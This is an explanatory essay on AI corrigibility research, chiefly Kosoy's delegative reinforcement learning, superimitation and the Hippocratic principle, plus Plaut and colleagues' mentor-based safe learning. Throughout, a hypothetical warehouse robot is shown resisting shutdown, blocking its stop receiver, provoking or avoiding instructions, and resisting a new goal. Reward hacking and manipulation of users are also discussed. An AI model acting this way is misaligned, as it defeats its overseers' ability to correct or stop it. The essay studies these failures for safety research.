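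The researcher Rohin Shah put a similar objection to Kosoy in 2019. In Shah's example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy gave the same answer as for Taylor's nuclear reactor, that the AI could not build what the advisor did not understand. This answer works less well for the pallets, since staff understand how to park one. Kosoy also described a "soft" version of the design that limits how far the AI's overall policy may depart from the advisor's. That could rule out the wall, because a robot that builds it every time behaves very differently from staff who would almost never build it.

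### Giving the off state a reward

Another possible repair is to keep the algorithm but give the off state a constant reward in every round, so that the robot no longer loses all future reward when it shuts down.

If the reward is below 0.8, the robot still resists. A reward of 0.7 reduces its loss from 0.8 to 0.1, but ignoring the request remains the only safe action. If the reward is above 0.8, the robot does better shut down than running, so it has a reason to get itself shut down. It might, for example, drive badly so that staff ask it to stop.

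The repair works at exactly 0.8 because complying and ignoring are then equally good at every discount factor, so an advisor who always complies is sane. The algorithm picks an optimal action that the advisor takes with probability greater than ε, so the robot complies. The robot also leaves the switch connected, because staff do and disconnecting it would gain nothing. The theorem applies unchanged, and even a confident robot accepts shutdown.

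But designers would have to know the value of continued work in advance. The robot might be in a busy warehouse, where it earns 0.8 per round, or a quiet one, where it earns 0.5.

| Reward for being off | Robot in the busy warehouse | Robot in the quiet warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | resists shutdown | resists shutdown |
| 0.5 | resists shutdown | is indifferent |
| 0.65 | resists shutdown | seeks shutdown |
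| 0.8 | is indifferent | seeks shutdown |
| 0.9 | seeks shutdown | seeks shutdown |

No constant makes the robot indifferent in both warehouses. A compromise of 0.65 can seem to work at first, while the robot is unsure which warehouse it is in. A sane advisor would ignore a stop request under one hypothesis and comply under the other, so the check fails whichever action the robot plans. The robot then delegates, and an employee who wants it off can switch it off. After a few weeks of high earnings, the robot concludes that the warehouse is busy and discards the other hypothesis. The next time staff ask it to stop, it ignores them without consulting anyone, even though it would have handed over control in a test during its first week.

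The value of continuing also changes over time. For a robot that must spend the next hundred rounds charging, with no reward meanwhile, that value is only about 0.29 at γ = 0.99. If being off gives a reward of 0.8, the robot would prefer being off to charging. The reward for being off would have to change with the robot's circumstances as well as its hypotheses. The compensation terms used in utility indifference are designed to do this.

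### The sign of the reward

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved more general results about how an agent's reward scale affects its attitude to shutdown. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and some related agents. These agents use models in which the probabilities of everything they might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes and does nothing more. They proved that, for a value-maximising agent, death in this sense is equivalent to entering an inescapable state with a reward of 0.

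The agent's behavior then depends on the sign of the other rewards. Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and the agent has at least one action worth more than 0, it never chooses certain death. If every reward is negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 is enough to turn an agent that avoids certain death into one that chooses it.

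Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it does because the reward for death stays at 0 while all the others change. Subtracting 1 only from the warehouse robot's reward for working produces the robot described earlier, which expected −0.2 per round and gained by being switched off. If we also subtract 1 from the reward for being off, the robot resists shutdown as before. In Kosoy's model, the off state is an ordinary state with its own reward, so designers can choose either arrangement.

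Neither produces a robot that works until staff ask it to stop. Martin and colleagues propose a different use for an agent that seeks death, as a "tripwire" that limits how powerful it becomes. The agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. The warehouse robot, for example, might drive down the lift shaft because that was quicker than waiting for someone to use the switch.

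Their paper also shows why an agent learns so little about shutdown from experience. An agent can observe only that it has survived. As AIXI goes on surviving, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it tends towards zero, even if the danger is real. The warehouse robot behaves similarly if it starts by giving equal probability to the hypotheses that staff switch it off in 1 per cent of rounds and that they never do. After a hundred rounds without a shutdown, it gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 27 per cent. After 458 rounds the probability is below 1 per cent, and the robot discards the hypothesis if Kosoy's threshold is set at η = 0.01. If staff do switch it off at that rate, the robot lasts that long only about one time in a hundred, and in the other 99 cases it is off and cannot use what it has learned.

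An agent that avoids danger altogether does not grow more confident in this way. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping would be safe and can go on believing that the cliff would kill it. In both examples, the agent needs another source of information about what its death would be like, which in Kosoy's design is the advisor.

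### Rewards that continue after the agent's death

In the 2019 exchange with Shah, Kosoy said that destroying the agent is "certainly a trap", because it is irreversible from the agent's point of view. Kosoy counted any breach of the boundary between the agent and its environment as destruction, and had earlier given the example of someone breaking into a robot's computer and changing its software. Staff who rewrote the robot's program would be doing much the same thing.

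To keep the agent out of corrupt states, in which it can no longer trust its rewards or its advisor, Kosoy replaces each such state in every hypothesis with an inescapable state that has a reward of 0. This makes sense for a state in which the robot has tampered with its own reward signal. But the replacement state is mathematically identical to the warehouse robot's off state, so the same method would also keep the robot away from shutdown.

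Kosoy does not think that agents should always protect themselves. The 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep one person alive. When assassins open fire, the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Doing so may destroy the robot and end its work as a bodyguard, but it could still be the best action if it gives the person time to escape.

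A constant reward for being destroyed cannot reliably produce this behaviour, because the value of the sacrifice depends on what happens afterwards. It is worth making if the person gets away, but may not be if a second assassin is waiting outside. Kosoy wrote in 2018 that the state after an agent's destruction should have a reward equal to the expected utility of the universe continuing without it. This leaves the problem of how an agent could learn that value, since it will not be there to observe it.

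The essay considers several ways of representing death. One is a special observation that the agent receives only after dying. Every death then looks the same and has the same reward, so the bodyguard cannot take the person's escape into account. Another treats the agent as a "ghost" that keeps watching the world but can no longer affect it. For example, an AI connected to a security camera might predict what the camera would show after the AI had been off for an hour. Different deaths could then have different values, but Kosoy calls the idea "very fragile" and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour.

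A model could also contain many dead states that look identical but have different rewards. Such a model could easily represent the bodyguard's choice, but the agent could never learn from observation which of these states its actions lead to. Kosoy concludes that such an agent would not be guaranteed to learn to do well.

Kosoy's preferred solution is to combine the dead states with delegation, since the advisor may know things about the world after the agent's death that the agent cannot find out. The model would divide all states into living and dead. In the dead states, the agent's actions have no effect, it can never return to life, and the rewards can be anything. In the living states, rewards must depend on facts that the agent can safely check by experiment. Kosoy thought it plausible that a regret bound could be proved under assumptions like these, but left the proof for future work.

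On corrigibility, the essay concludes that the agent "will assist with its own shutdown" if the advisor responds to a delegation by shutting it down and this fits a reward function that the agent considers possible. Kosoy expects the same to hold for any subagents the agent creates. Creating one may be irreversible, so the agent would need the advisor's approval. The warehouse robot could not load its program onto a second machine that lacks a stop receiver if staff would never do that themselves.

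Suppose the robot has several hypotheses about how much it is worth to be off after staff have asked it to stop. This is more promising than a constant reward. Moving boxes provides no evidence about that worth, so the robot can know every floor in the building and still be unsure. When staff ask it to stop, it delegates, and the advisor switches it off. Its earnings alone cannot remove the doubt that makes it hand over control, whereas a few weeks of earnings were enough in the earlier example. The 2019 theorem does not cover such a robot, because the theorem assumes that every hypothesis has the same reward function.

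The advisor's behaviour does provide evidence. Suppose again that continuing to work is worth 0.8, and let x be the value of being off after a request. A sane advisor would disconnect the switch if x were below 0.8 and try to provoke a request if x were above it. Most staff do neither, and they comply when asked. They count as sane only if x is exactly 0.8, or if the reward function penalises tampering with the switch and provoking requests. The designers therefore need to include at least one hypothesis that meets one of these conditions. Otherwise, ordinary obedient behaviour contradicts every hypothesis the robot considers possible, and Kosoy's conclusion about shutdown no longer follows.

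Kosoy regards the strict assumptions about the advisor as a starting point. In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy described making as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, solving the problem, and then relaxing the assumptions. Assuming a sane advisor is one stage in that process, and a later proposal requires less of the advisor. But Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) still lists traps among the key problems to solve.

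The overview adds that traps are especially serious when an agent deals with others, because the others remember what happened. If nothing can erase those memories, every interaction is irreversible. Staff may never again trust a robot near the loading bay after it refuses one request to stop, so refusing can also cause a permanent loss. In Kosoy's framework, the robot would weigh that loss against the 0.8 per round it gives up by complying.

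## Agents that learn their goal from a person, and what a change of goal looks like to them

Plain delegative reinforcement learning can't represent a modification of the agent's goal, because the agent sees its rewards directly, as Kosoy notes, and every hypothesis it considers contains the same reward function. The warehouse robot can therefore learn from advice that a floor is weak, but not that boxes were the wrong thing to count.

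Staff might try to change the goal anyway. Suppose they want the robot to clear aisles, and doing so shifts enough boxes to earn 0.2 per round by the old measure. As the discount factor approaches 1, accepting the change is worth 0.2 to the robot and refusing is worth 0.8. Modification is then a trap in Kosoy's sense, like shutdown, and a sane advisor would never accept it on the robot's behalf.

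A robot that does not yet know its reward function might have a reason to listen to a person. Kosoy described such an agent in 2017 in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Learning the goal by watching the advisor

The agent in this design doesn't know its environment or its reward function, but the advisor knows both. Each of the agent's hypotheses combines a rule for how the world responds, a reward function, and a rule for how the advisor behaves. The agent never observes a reward, so it learns about the goal mainly from what the advisor does when the agent delegates. Kosoy classifies the design as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of models in which a person knows the reward and a machine must infer it.

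The advisor's choices are useful evidence only if the advisor is fairly rational. Let L be the value that an action loses compared with the best action available. Kosoy requires that

P(advisor takes the action) ≤ e^(−βL) × P(advisor takes their most common action)

where β measures how rational the advisor is. The costlier a mistake, the rarer it has to be.

If the planning horizon t and β are both 1,000, a robot that spends one round on the wrong job loses 0.8 for that round, or 0.0008 on the normalised scale. The advisor may therefore do the wrong job up to 45 per cent as often as the right one. Driving onto a rotten floor loses the whole 0.8 on that scale, and the limit on how often the advisor may do that is a decimal with more than 340 zeros after the point. So this advisor may in principle enter a trap. The sane advisor of the later design may never do so, but it may waste far more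 time.

The agent delegates unless its current beliefs give some action an expected loss below 1/(βt^(1/3)), which is 0.0001 here. Suppose the robot thinks its goal is equally likely to be moving boxes or clearing aisles, and that a round is worth 0.8 at the right job and nothing at the wrong one. Each job has an expected loss of 0.0004, so the robot delegates. If the goal is boxes, an advisor who is only just rational enough moves boxes in 69 per cent of these rounds and clears aisles in the other 31. Once the robot has seen three more rounds of boxes than of aisles, it gives aisles a probability of about 8 per cent. Moving boxes now has an expected loss of 0.00007, so the robot stops delegating.

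The robot may then be wrong permanently, because it never receives a reward that would correct it. An 8 per cent chance of spending a lifetime on the wrong job means an average loss of about 0.07. The guarantee allows losses of this size at short horizons but requires smaller ones at longer horizons. When t and β are both a million, the robot waits for a lead of six rounds, which leaves a chance of less than 1 per cent that it has picked the wrong job.

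Kosoy shows that the agent delegates at most on the order of t^(2/3) times over a horizon of t rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 delegations for a horizon of 1,000 rounds and 10,000 for a horizon of a million. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds it is about 460, compared with the ten that the later design needs.

A reader of the post worked out where the exponent comes from. About t rounds matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, and the agent loses at most 1/(βt^(1/3)) in each round it acts alone, so its own mistakes lose it about t^(2/3)/β in total. It also loses from delegating, because the advisor makes mistakes. A mistake that loses L has a probability of at most e^(−βL), and L × e^(−βL) never exceeds 0.37/β, so each delegation loses on the order of 1/β. The agent delegates about t^(2/3) times, which also loses about t^(2/3)/β in total. A stricter threshold would reduce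 the loss from acting alone and increase the loss from delegating, and this threshold balances the two. Both losses shrink towards zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which is the condition Kosoy puts on the advisor.

Under that condition, the agent does nearly as well as the best policy for the true environment and the true reward, if its hypotheses include both. Kosoy gives an example with three actions, where one is a trap, one gives no reward and one gives a reward of 1. The advisor alone is guaranteed only slightly more than half of the available reward. The agent learns which action the advisor prefers and eventually gets nearly all of it.

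Kosoy admits that it is unrealistic to assume an advisor who knows the environment exactly, so a further result covers an advisor who only has beliefs about it. The agent must regard those beliefs as calibrated. For example, if staff give a certain kind of floor a 1 per cent chance of being weak, the robot must expect such floors to be weak 1 per cent of the time. The agent then converges to the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs, so if staff are sure that a rotten floor is sound, the robot will drive across it. Kosoy argues that nobody can expect more, because when nothing reveals a trap in advance, an agent can rely only on what its designers already know.

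### Corrupt states

The agent learns its goal from the advisor, so it could go badly wrong if something happened to the advisor. Kosoy calls the resulting situations corrupt states, and says they can arise when somebody sabotages the channel that carries the advisor's choices to the agent, manipulates the advisor, or replaces the advisor with someone else.

In the 2017 post, corruption is permanent, and a rational advisor avoids it as if the agent would act as badly as possible from then on. Kosoy thought this was much too strong, because an agent that had already learned a lot might notice the corruption and continue without the advisor. Later that year, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* replaced the definition with a more general one, which assigns each action a loss that accounts for how readily the advisor takes it.

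Plain delegative reinforcement learning uses the simpler method already described, which replaces each corrupt state with an inescapable one worth 0. The method works if an uncorrupted advisor never does anything that leads to corruption. For example, staff never paint over the camera that films them, so the robot never does either. MIRI reports that Kosoy left this application to corruption out of the 2019 paper for lack of space.

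An agent of this kind resists corruption only before it happens. Once the agent is in the replacement state, all its actions have the same value, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Staff give the robot a new goal

Suppose the staff did want boxes moved, and the robot has learned this. A year later they decide that clear aisles matter more and tell the robot. Kosoy does not work through this case, but the definitions allow at least three readings of the announcement, and the robot's response depends on which of these its hypotheses include.

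**Evidence about a fixed goal.** The simplest hypotheses are that the goal has always been boxes or that it has always been aisles. A robot with only these hypotheses cannot represent a change of mind, so it can only infer which goal was right all along. Suppose it assigns such an announcement a probability of 90 per cent if the goal was always aisles, and 1 per cent if it was always boxes, to allow for a misread memo. The table shows how its response depends on how much of the advisor's behaviour it has already seen.

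| Lead of box rounds over aisle rounds | Probability of aisles before the announcement | Probability of aisles afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | clears aisles |
| 3 | 8% | 89% | clears aisles |
| 5 | 2% | 62% | delegates |
| 10 | 0.03% | 3% | keeps moving boxes |

The robot stops asking about its goal at a lead of three, but the lead can still reach ten if the robot delegates for other reasons, such as being unsure about a floor. At a lead of ten, it takes the announcement of a new goal for a mistake. If staff come to install the new goal, the robot expects to earn 0.78 by keeping the old one and 0.02 by giving it up. The staff's earlier teaching has made it so confident in the old goal that it resists the change.

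The design also allows rewards that depend on the whole history, so a single fixed goal can include the change, such as moving boxes until staff announce otherwise and then clearing aisles. A robot with this goal switches jobs when told. But if a round of moving boxes is worth 0.8 before the announcement and a round of clearing aisles is worth 0.5 after it, the robot would prefer that the announcement never came, and it gains by hiding whatever might prompt one. If clearing aisles is worth 0.9 instead, the robot has a motive to provoke the announcement. Only equal values remove both motives, and designers would face the same difficulty as with a constant reward for being off.

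To the robot, a manager with new priorities looks much like an advisor whom somebody has manipulated or replaced. If the new instruction counts as corruption under the robot's hypotheses, everything after it is worth 0, and the robot has as much reason to prevent it as to avoid a rotten floor. The robot might keep away from the office where staff review its work, to avoid receiving the instruction. If the instruction comes anyway, the robot no longer has a preference between clearing aisles and ignoring them.

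We would want this reaction if a thief were giving the orders. The robot can learn to tell a thief from a manager only before the new orders arrive, because afterwards it no longer treats what the person does as evidence. If staff who take over during a delegation often drop one job and start another when the manager tells them to, the robot has seen uncorrupted advisors accept new orders, so it can rule out corruption when new orders come from the manager.

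The robot may have treated the announcement as **an impossible event**, with a probability of 0 under every hypothesis. Kosoy's algorithm then resets the hypotheses to equal probabilities, so the robot is as unsure of its goal as on its first day. It delegates, sees staff clearing aisles, and learns the new goal. This is the most cooperative of the responses but the least dependable, since Kosoy describes the reset as arbitrary. If its designer had instead made it ignore impossible observations, the robot would have kept moving boxes.

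### The exchange with Rohin Shah

In 2019 Shah questioned whether Kosoy's emphasis on traps was necessary. Shah thought an AI was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about an AI that deliberately worked against people.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also count as ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel does so on purpose, but it also lacks a true model of which states are corrupt. Kosoy's other example was a hypothesis that itself amounts to a scheming agent. It predicts everything correctly for a year, then predicts that some disastrous action will be harmless. The true hypothesis has predicted just as well, so the agent is still considering it when the two disagree. The agent notices the disagreement and delegates to the advisor, whose action gives it evidence against the false hypothesis.

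Shah doubted that this dealt with reward hacking, in which an agent pursues high reward in ways its designers did not intend. The agent in delegative reinforcement learning maximises a specific reward function and cannot learn that it should maximise a different one. Shah did not see much progress in a guarantee that ensures safety only by keeping the agent away from every place where hacking is possible.

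Kosoy asked whether an agent should ever explore a state in which somebody has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards. Shah agreed that it should not, but objected that the method works only if the agent starts with the right hypotheses, and that finding those looked like the main difficulty. Kosoy answered that finding them should be no harder than finding the hypotheses that any generally intelligent AI needs. Shah doubted this, expecting far more hypotheses to fit capable behaviour than to fit behaviour that was both capable and safe. Kosoy replied that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity must already model the world and its people in detail, so modelling an advisor as well is not much harder. They did not settle this. For a change of goal, Shah's argument seems stronger, because a robot can predict its staff well and still class their new instruction as corruption.

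They also discussed Shah's paperclip gadget, and Kosoy conceded that the diary meant to prevent such plans had a weakness. The agent could write down every argument for its plan that the advisor might think of and leave out all the arguments against it. Kosoy hoped to fix this with ideas from debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

Shah asked whether the method offered any safety beyond having a person review each of the AI's actions, or was just a more efficient way to get the same safety. Kosoy said the current version was "more or less the latter", though the review should be conservative. The "soft" version would differ because it would have the AI act like the advisor on their "best day".

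Having the robot review plans instead of a person has a drawback when people change their minds. A human reviewer who now cares about aisles can immediately start rejecting plans to move boxes. The robot reviews plans by calculating from what it has learned about the advisor, so its review reflects the change only if it has also learned how the advisor responds to new priorities.

### Kosoy's case against aiming at corrigibility

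In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's own beliefs. Kosoy proposes this standard instead of treating resistance to modification as the main thing to prevent. Kosoy argues that a rational user choosing which AI to run would choose this one, because the user can only judge which AI is better by their own values and beliefs. Kosoy answers the objection that the user should prefer an AI with more accurate beliefs by arguing that an AI can start from the user's beliefs and still do better, since it will gather more evidence.

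Kosoy calls corrigibility "not especially natural" as a concept, and so hard to formalise and build. Part of the reason is a paradox Kosoy raised in an earlier discussion. People want to modify an AI mainly because they made a mistake when they built it. If they could make a mistake that ruined its goal, they could also make one that ruined its willingness to accept correction. A designer therefore has to assume that some part of the system is free of mistakes, and corrigibility has no definite meaning until the designer specifies which part.

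Kosoy thinks corrigibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI could in theory resist modification and always do the right thing, although Kosoy would treat resistance in practice as "an enormous red flag". A corrigible AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed correcting. In Kosoy's view, corrigibility should provide a margin for error around an approximately correct goal, and its advocates need to specify how wide the margin is and what kinds of error it covers.

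One commenter replied that people who want corrigibility may think they understand a few simple properties of obedience but have no idea how to specify human values. They could build a slightly subhuman AI with those properties and study it while they worked out the rest. Kosoy doubted that this was the motive at MIRI, where the concept originated, because researchers there did not expect to have time for such study.

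The commenter's point weakens the paradox, because mistakes are not equally likely in every part of a design. Carey and Everitt define obedience without mentioning what the person values, so a designer could get the values wrong and the obedience right. The harder problem is making an agent want to keep a simple rule when its goal gives it a reason to get around the rule, as with the robot that builds a wall of pallets in front of its own receiver.

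Kosoy also disagrees with MIRI about which AI is easiest to align. MIRI favoured a system confined to a narrow domain, such as designing very small machines, because it thought a restricted system would be easier to make safe. Kosoy thinks a full superintelligence would be easier to align, as she explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running page of notes and replies. Confidence that it was aligned would have to come before anyone switched it on, from a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions were supported by experiments and other sciences. Someone with that confidence has less need for an AI that accepts correction afterwards.

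### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy thinks some weak forms of corrigibility may be feasible, and gives the Hippocratic principle as an example. An AI that follows it should not make things worse, judged by the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. A user who already has such an AI can expect running it to go at least as well as thinking further about other designs.

The formal version compares two policies in each hypothesis, one in which the user stays in control and one in which the AI acts:

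average over hypotheses of max(0, value under the user − value under the AI) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number, and the condition must hold no matter when we measure the result. Taking the maximum with 0 means the AI cannot offset harm under one hypothesis with benefits under another.

In the warehouse example, once box rounds lead by ten and the announcement has been made, the robot assigns a probability of 3 per cent to aisles being the true goal. An agent that maximises its expected reward resists the new goal, because it is 97 per cent likely to be right. Under the Hippocratic principle, the robot must also consider the 3 per cent chance that it is wrong. If aisles are the true goal, staff left to themselves would install that goal and get 0.8, but they would get nothing if the robot resisted. The average shortfall from resisting is about 0.023, which exceeds ε = 0.01, so the principle forbids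 the robot to resist.

At a lead of twelve, however, the probability of aisles after the announcement is only 0.6 per cent, the shortfall falls to about 0.005, and the principle no longer prevents the robot from resisting. Kosoy would reply that this hardly ever happens when resisting does harm. The principle assumes that the agent has reliable information about the user, and if the modification really is an improvement, reliable information will not make the agent nearly certain that resisting is harmless. This holds for a fixed goal. If staff had wanted aisles from the start, the advisor would build up a lead of twelve box rounds only about once in 15,000 cases. But if they wanted boxes last year and want aisles now, the lead reflects what they wanted last year. The information was reliable when the robot gathered it, but it has made the robot confident about a goal that the staff have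 since given up.

An AI could satisfy the principle by delegating in every round, so Kosoy also sketched a way to do better. The user repeatedly reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail at a task, and by when, if they carry on alone. The AI learns how the user tends to act and report. It then plans a short manoeuvre by quantilising, which means choosing at random among the best few things the user might have done, as ranked by the user's own report at the end of the manoeuvre. The AI then repeats the process from the new position.

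Quantilising limits the risk that the AI corrupts the user to get a good report. If the user's own behaviour would lead to corruption one time in a thousand, and the AI chooses from the best tenth of that behaviour, its chance of causing corruption is at most one in a hundred. Kosoy thinks such an agent would accept an upgrade. To resist, it would need a plan that stayed close to what the user might do anyway and also ended with a favourable report from the user, and such a plan is unlikely to exist.

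This argument does not require the agent to be unsure of its goal, which makes it the most promising of Kosoy's proposals for a confident agent. But it depends heavily on the reports. A commenter compared the problem to chess, where computers win partly through moves that people misjudge, and worried that a powerful AI would find many actions that users rated highly for the wrong reasons. Kosoy accepted that an AI with this restriction might be unable to compete with an unrestricted one, but thought it might be good enough.

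### Superimitation

Kosoy's preferred proposal, superimitation, has no such restriction. An AI works out what a particular person is trying to achieve and then pursues the same aims much more effectively. The 2023 overview gives these steps.

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
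3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using in each hypothesis the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

The AI identifies its user as the person with whom it interacts most quickly and directly, such as someone who is reading its screen and being filmed by its camera when it starts up. To infer the user's utility function, it looks for goals that are simple to describe and that the user's behaviour serves well. Requiring simplicity rules out the explanation that the user just wants to do exactly what they do, which would fit any behaviour.

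The AI can also tell from cause and effect when it began to influence the user, and it learns only from the user as they were before that. An AI that served whatever the user came to want could succeed by changing what the user wants. The warehouse robot might persuade its manager to be delighted with one box a day. Under superimitation that would gain it nothing, because its goal is what the manager wanted before they met. The AI does not need to have seen every choice the manager might make. Kosoy treats the user as a program, so the AI can consider what the same program would have done in other circumstances.

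This deals with manipulation more directly than the corrupt states do, since the AI has no motive to manipulate and needs no list of ways to corrupt a person. But Kosoy also considers it an advantage that the AI pursues its goal without limits on its methods or the size of its effects. The steps contain no instruction to stop when asked, so if the user wants an AI that can be switched off, the AI has to discover that along with the user's other preferences.

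### If the learned values are wrong

Skalse and Abate, two computer scientists at Oxford, explain that different preferences can produce the same behaviour, so an observer can often identify what a person wants only in part. Staff who clear an aisle before they move boxes down it may care about clear aisles, or only about moving the boxes. Once the warehouse installs an overhead conveyor and boxes no longer need aisles, only staff who care about clear aisles will keep clearing them.

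Kosoy believes that preferring simple explanations can solve much of this problem, but the mathematics is unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour would determine its utility function up to minor differences, and later noted that this is false as stated, though other versions may hold. People are far from perfectly rational, and Kosoy concedes that errors in inferring their values might cancel out the benefit of pursuing those values more effectively.

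If the AI is still unsure of its goal, the staff's protest that the aisles are blocked gives it more evidence about what they wanted all along, and so a reason to stop and listen. In the off-switch game, the same kind of uncertainty is the AI's reason for allowing shutdown. An AI that has confidently settled on boxes will explain the protest some other way. It may conclude that the noise of the conveyor annoys the staff, or that they are wrong about their own interests. By Kosoy's standard such an AI is misaligned, so the standard gives no guidance on how it should behave, even though this is the case in which people would most want to be able to modify it.

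### If the user's values change

Critics sometimes object that people have no single utility function, or have one that changes over time. Kosoy replies that the framework may need extending, or that the problem may resolve itself. A person's earlier and later selves might behave like one agent, because each can see that the others reason as it does and that all benefit from cooperating. As with the assumptions about the advisor, Kosoy prefers to start with the simplest case, here a user with fixed values.

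For now, whether the AI accepts a new goal depends on what the user wanted at the start. A manager might want boxes moved this year and also want to be free to decide differently next year. An AI that had learned both wishes would accept the new goal, because doing so would serve the manager's original values. Another manager might care only about boxes and give no thought to changing their mind. If that manager later did change their mind, the AI would keep serving their original wishes and would have the usual reasons to resist modification.

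The feature that protects the user from manipulation makes this harder to fix. An AI that ignores any wish formed under its influence gains nothing by implanting one, but in a warehouse it runs, nearly every later wish will be partly a result of its actions. The manager may have come to care about aisles because the robot moved boxes so well that the aisles filled up. Hudson mentions that a system working as intended could change its developers' preferences in this way. To honour those changes and still have no motive to manipulate, an AI would need to distinguish honest influence from manipulation, which superimitation does not require.

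### Where the proposal stands

Superimitation is still an informal proposal, and no theorem about alignment supports it. The plan in the 2023 overview was to first solve the underlying problems in the theory of agents, then study a rigorous but unrealistic model, and only later make the assumptions realistic. Kosoy has since renamed the proposal Computational Superimitation.

The proposal rests on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent cares about which computations take place anywhere in the universe rather than about its own observations. Under the original version, an AI would disregard a user's wish for certain computations never to run, such as simulations of suffering people. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, removed this limitation by changing how the theory determines which computations a physical universe contains. The revised theory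 can represent a wider range of human values, but the revision does not address what happens when those values change.

The group working on the theory is very small. Kosoy's undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, sought money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing. It lists a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. It describes superimitation as "one candidate approach" and gives the team's main areas of work as learning theory, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. Kosoy gauged interest in a mentorship programme in February 2025 and invited applications in January 2026.

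In a 2025 discussion, Kosoy still called superimitation the best guess about how to create aligned AI. Kosoy thought no method was likely to reduce the risk much within two years, but that the time left was more likely than not over 15 years. Kosoy hopes the group will eventually build a superintelligence based on superimitation. This would happen only after the theory is far more developed and tests on scaled-down models have checked its assumptions, and only when the group can't wait any longer because others are about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause. The group says it would support a worldwide moratorium that also applied to its own work.

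## Learning safely by asking a mentor for help

Kosoy's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy for its environment, so it excludes an advisor who accepts permanent shutdown. Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and colleagues instead compare the agent with the advisor, whom they call a mentor. Their theorems hold even if the mentor is bad at the job or stops work when asked.

Plaut and colleagues' first result, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, concerns an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any error that nobody can repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward.

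### The mentor as the standard

In the 2025 model, the agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, and multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the agent's whole life without one. A payoff of 0.999 in every round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

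In the 2026 theorem, regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then act separately. If the warehouse robot falls through a floor that the mentor would have avoided, every later round adds to its regret. Plaut and colleagues note that regret usually means the gap from an optimal policy, and that their definition also covers mentors who are not optimal.

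### What the agent needs besides a mentor

The agent has to apply what it learns in one state to others, since it may never see exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation": the mentor's action in one state is almost as good in a similar state. In symbols,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

where μ is the payoff, π(s) is what the mentor does in state s, and L measures how quickly a lesson stops applying as states become less alike. If staff drive over a 3 mm crack, driving over a 3.1 mm crack should be nearly as safe as whatever they would do there. The 2026 theorem makes the same assumption about the probabilities of the next state.

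Even this doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a corridor has 10,000 sections. In each section, one side is safe and the other carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster per trip, and knowing the safe side in one section doesn't help predict it in another. A robot makes a million trips to random points in the corridor but asks only 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost sure to cause a catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

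The mentor's policy must therefore come from a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of situations can force on the best learner. This condition excludes some very simple classes. For example, if staff cross any crack narrower than some fixed width, an adversary can keep choosing widths close to the limit and force mistakes forever. A second condition covers this case by requiring a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on how varied the class's policies can be, and situations that are not too concentrated on a few special cases.

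### When a state is unfamiliar enough to ask

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a check on how familiar the state is. In each round:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored examples for the most similar state in which the mentor took *that same action*.
3. If the distance to that state is greater than a threshold ε, or there is no such state, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and stores the example.
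4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

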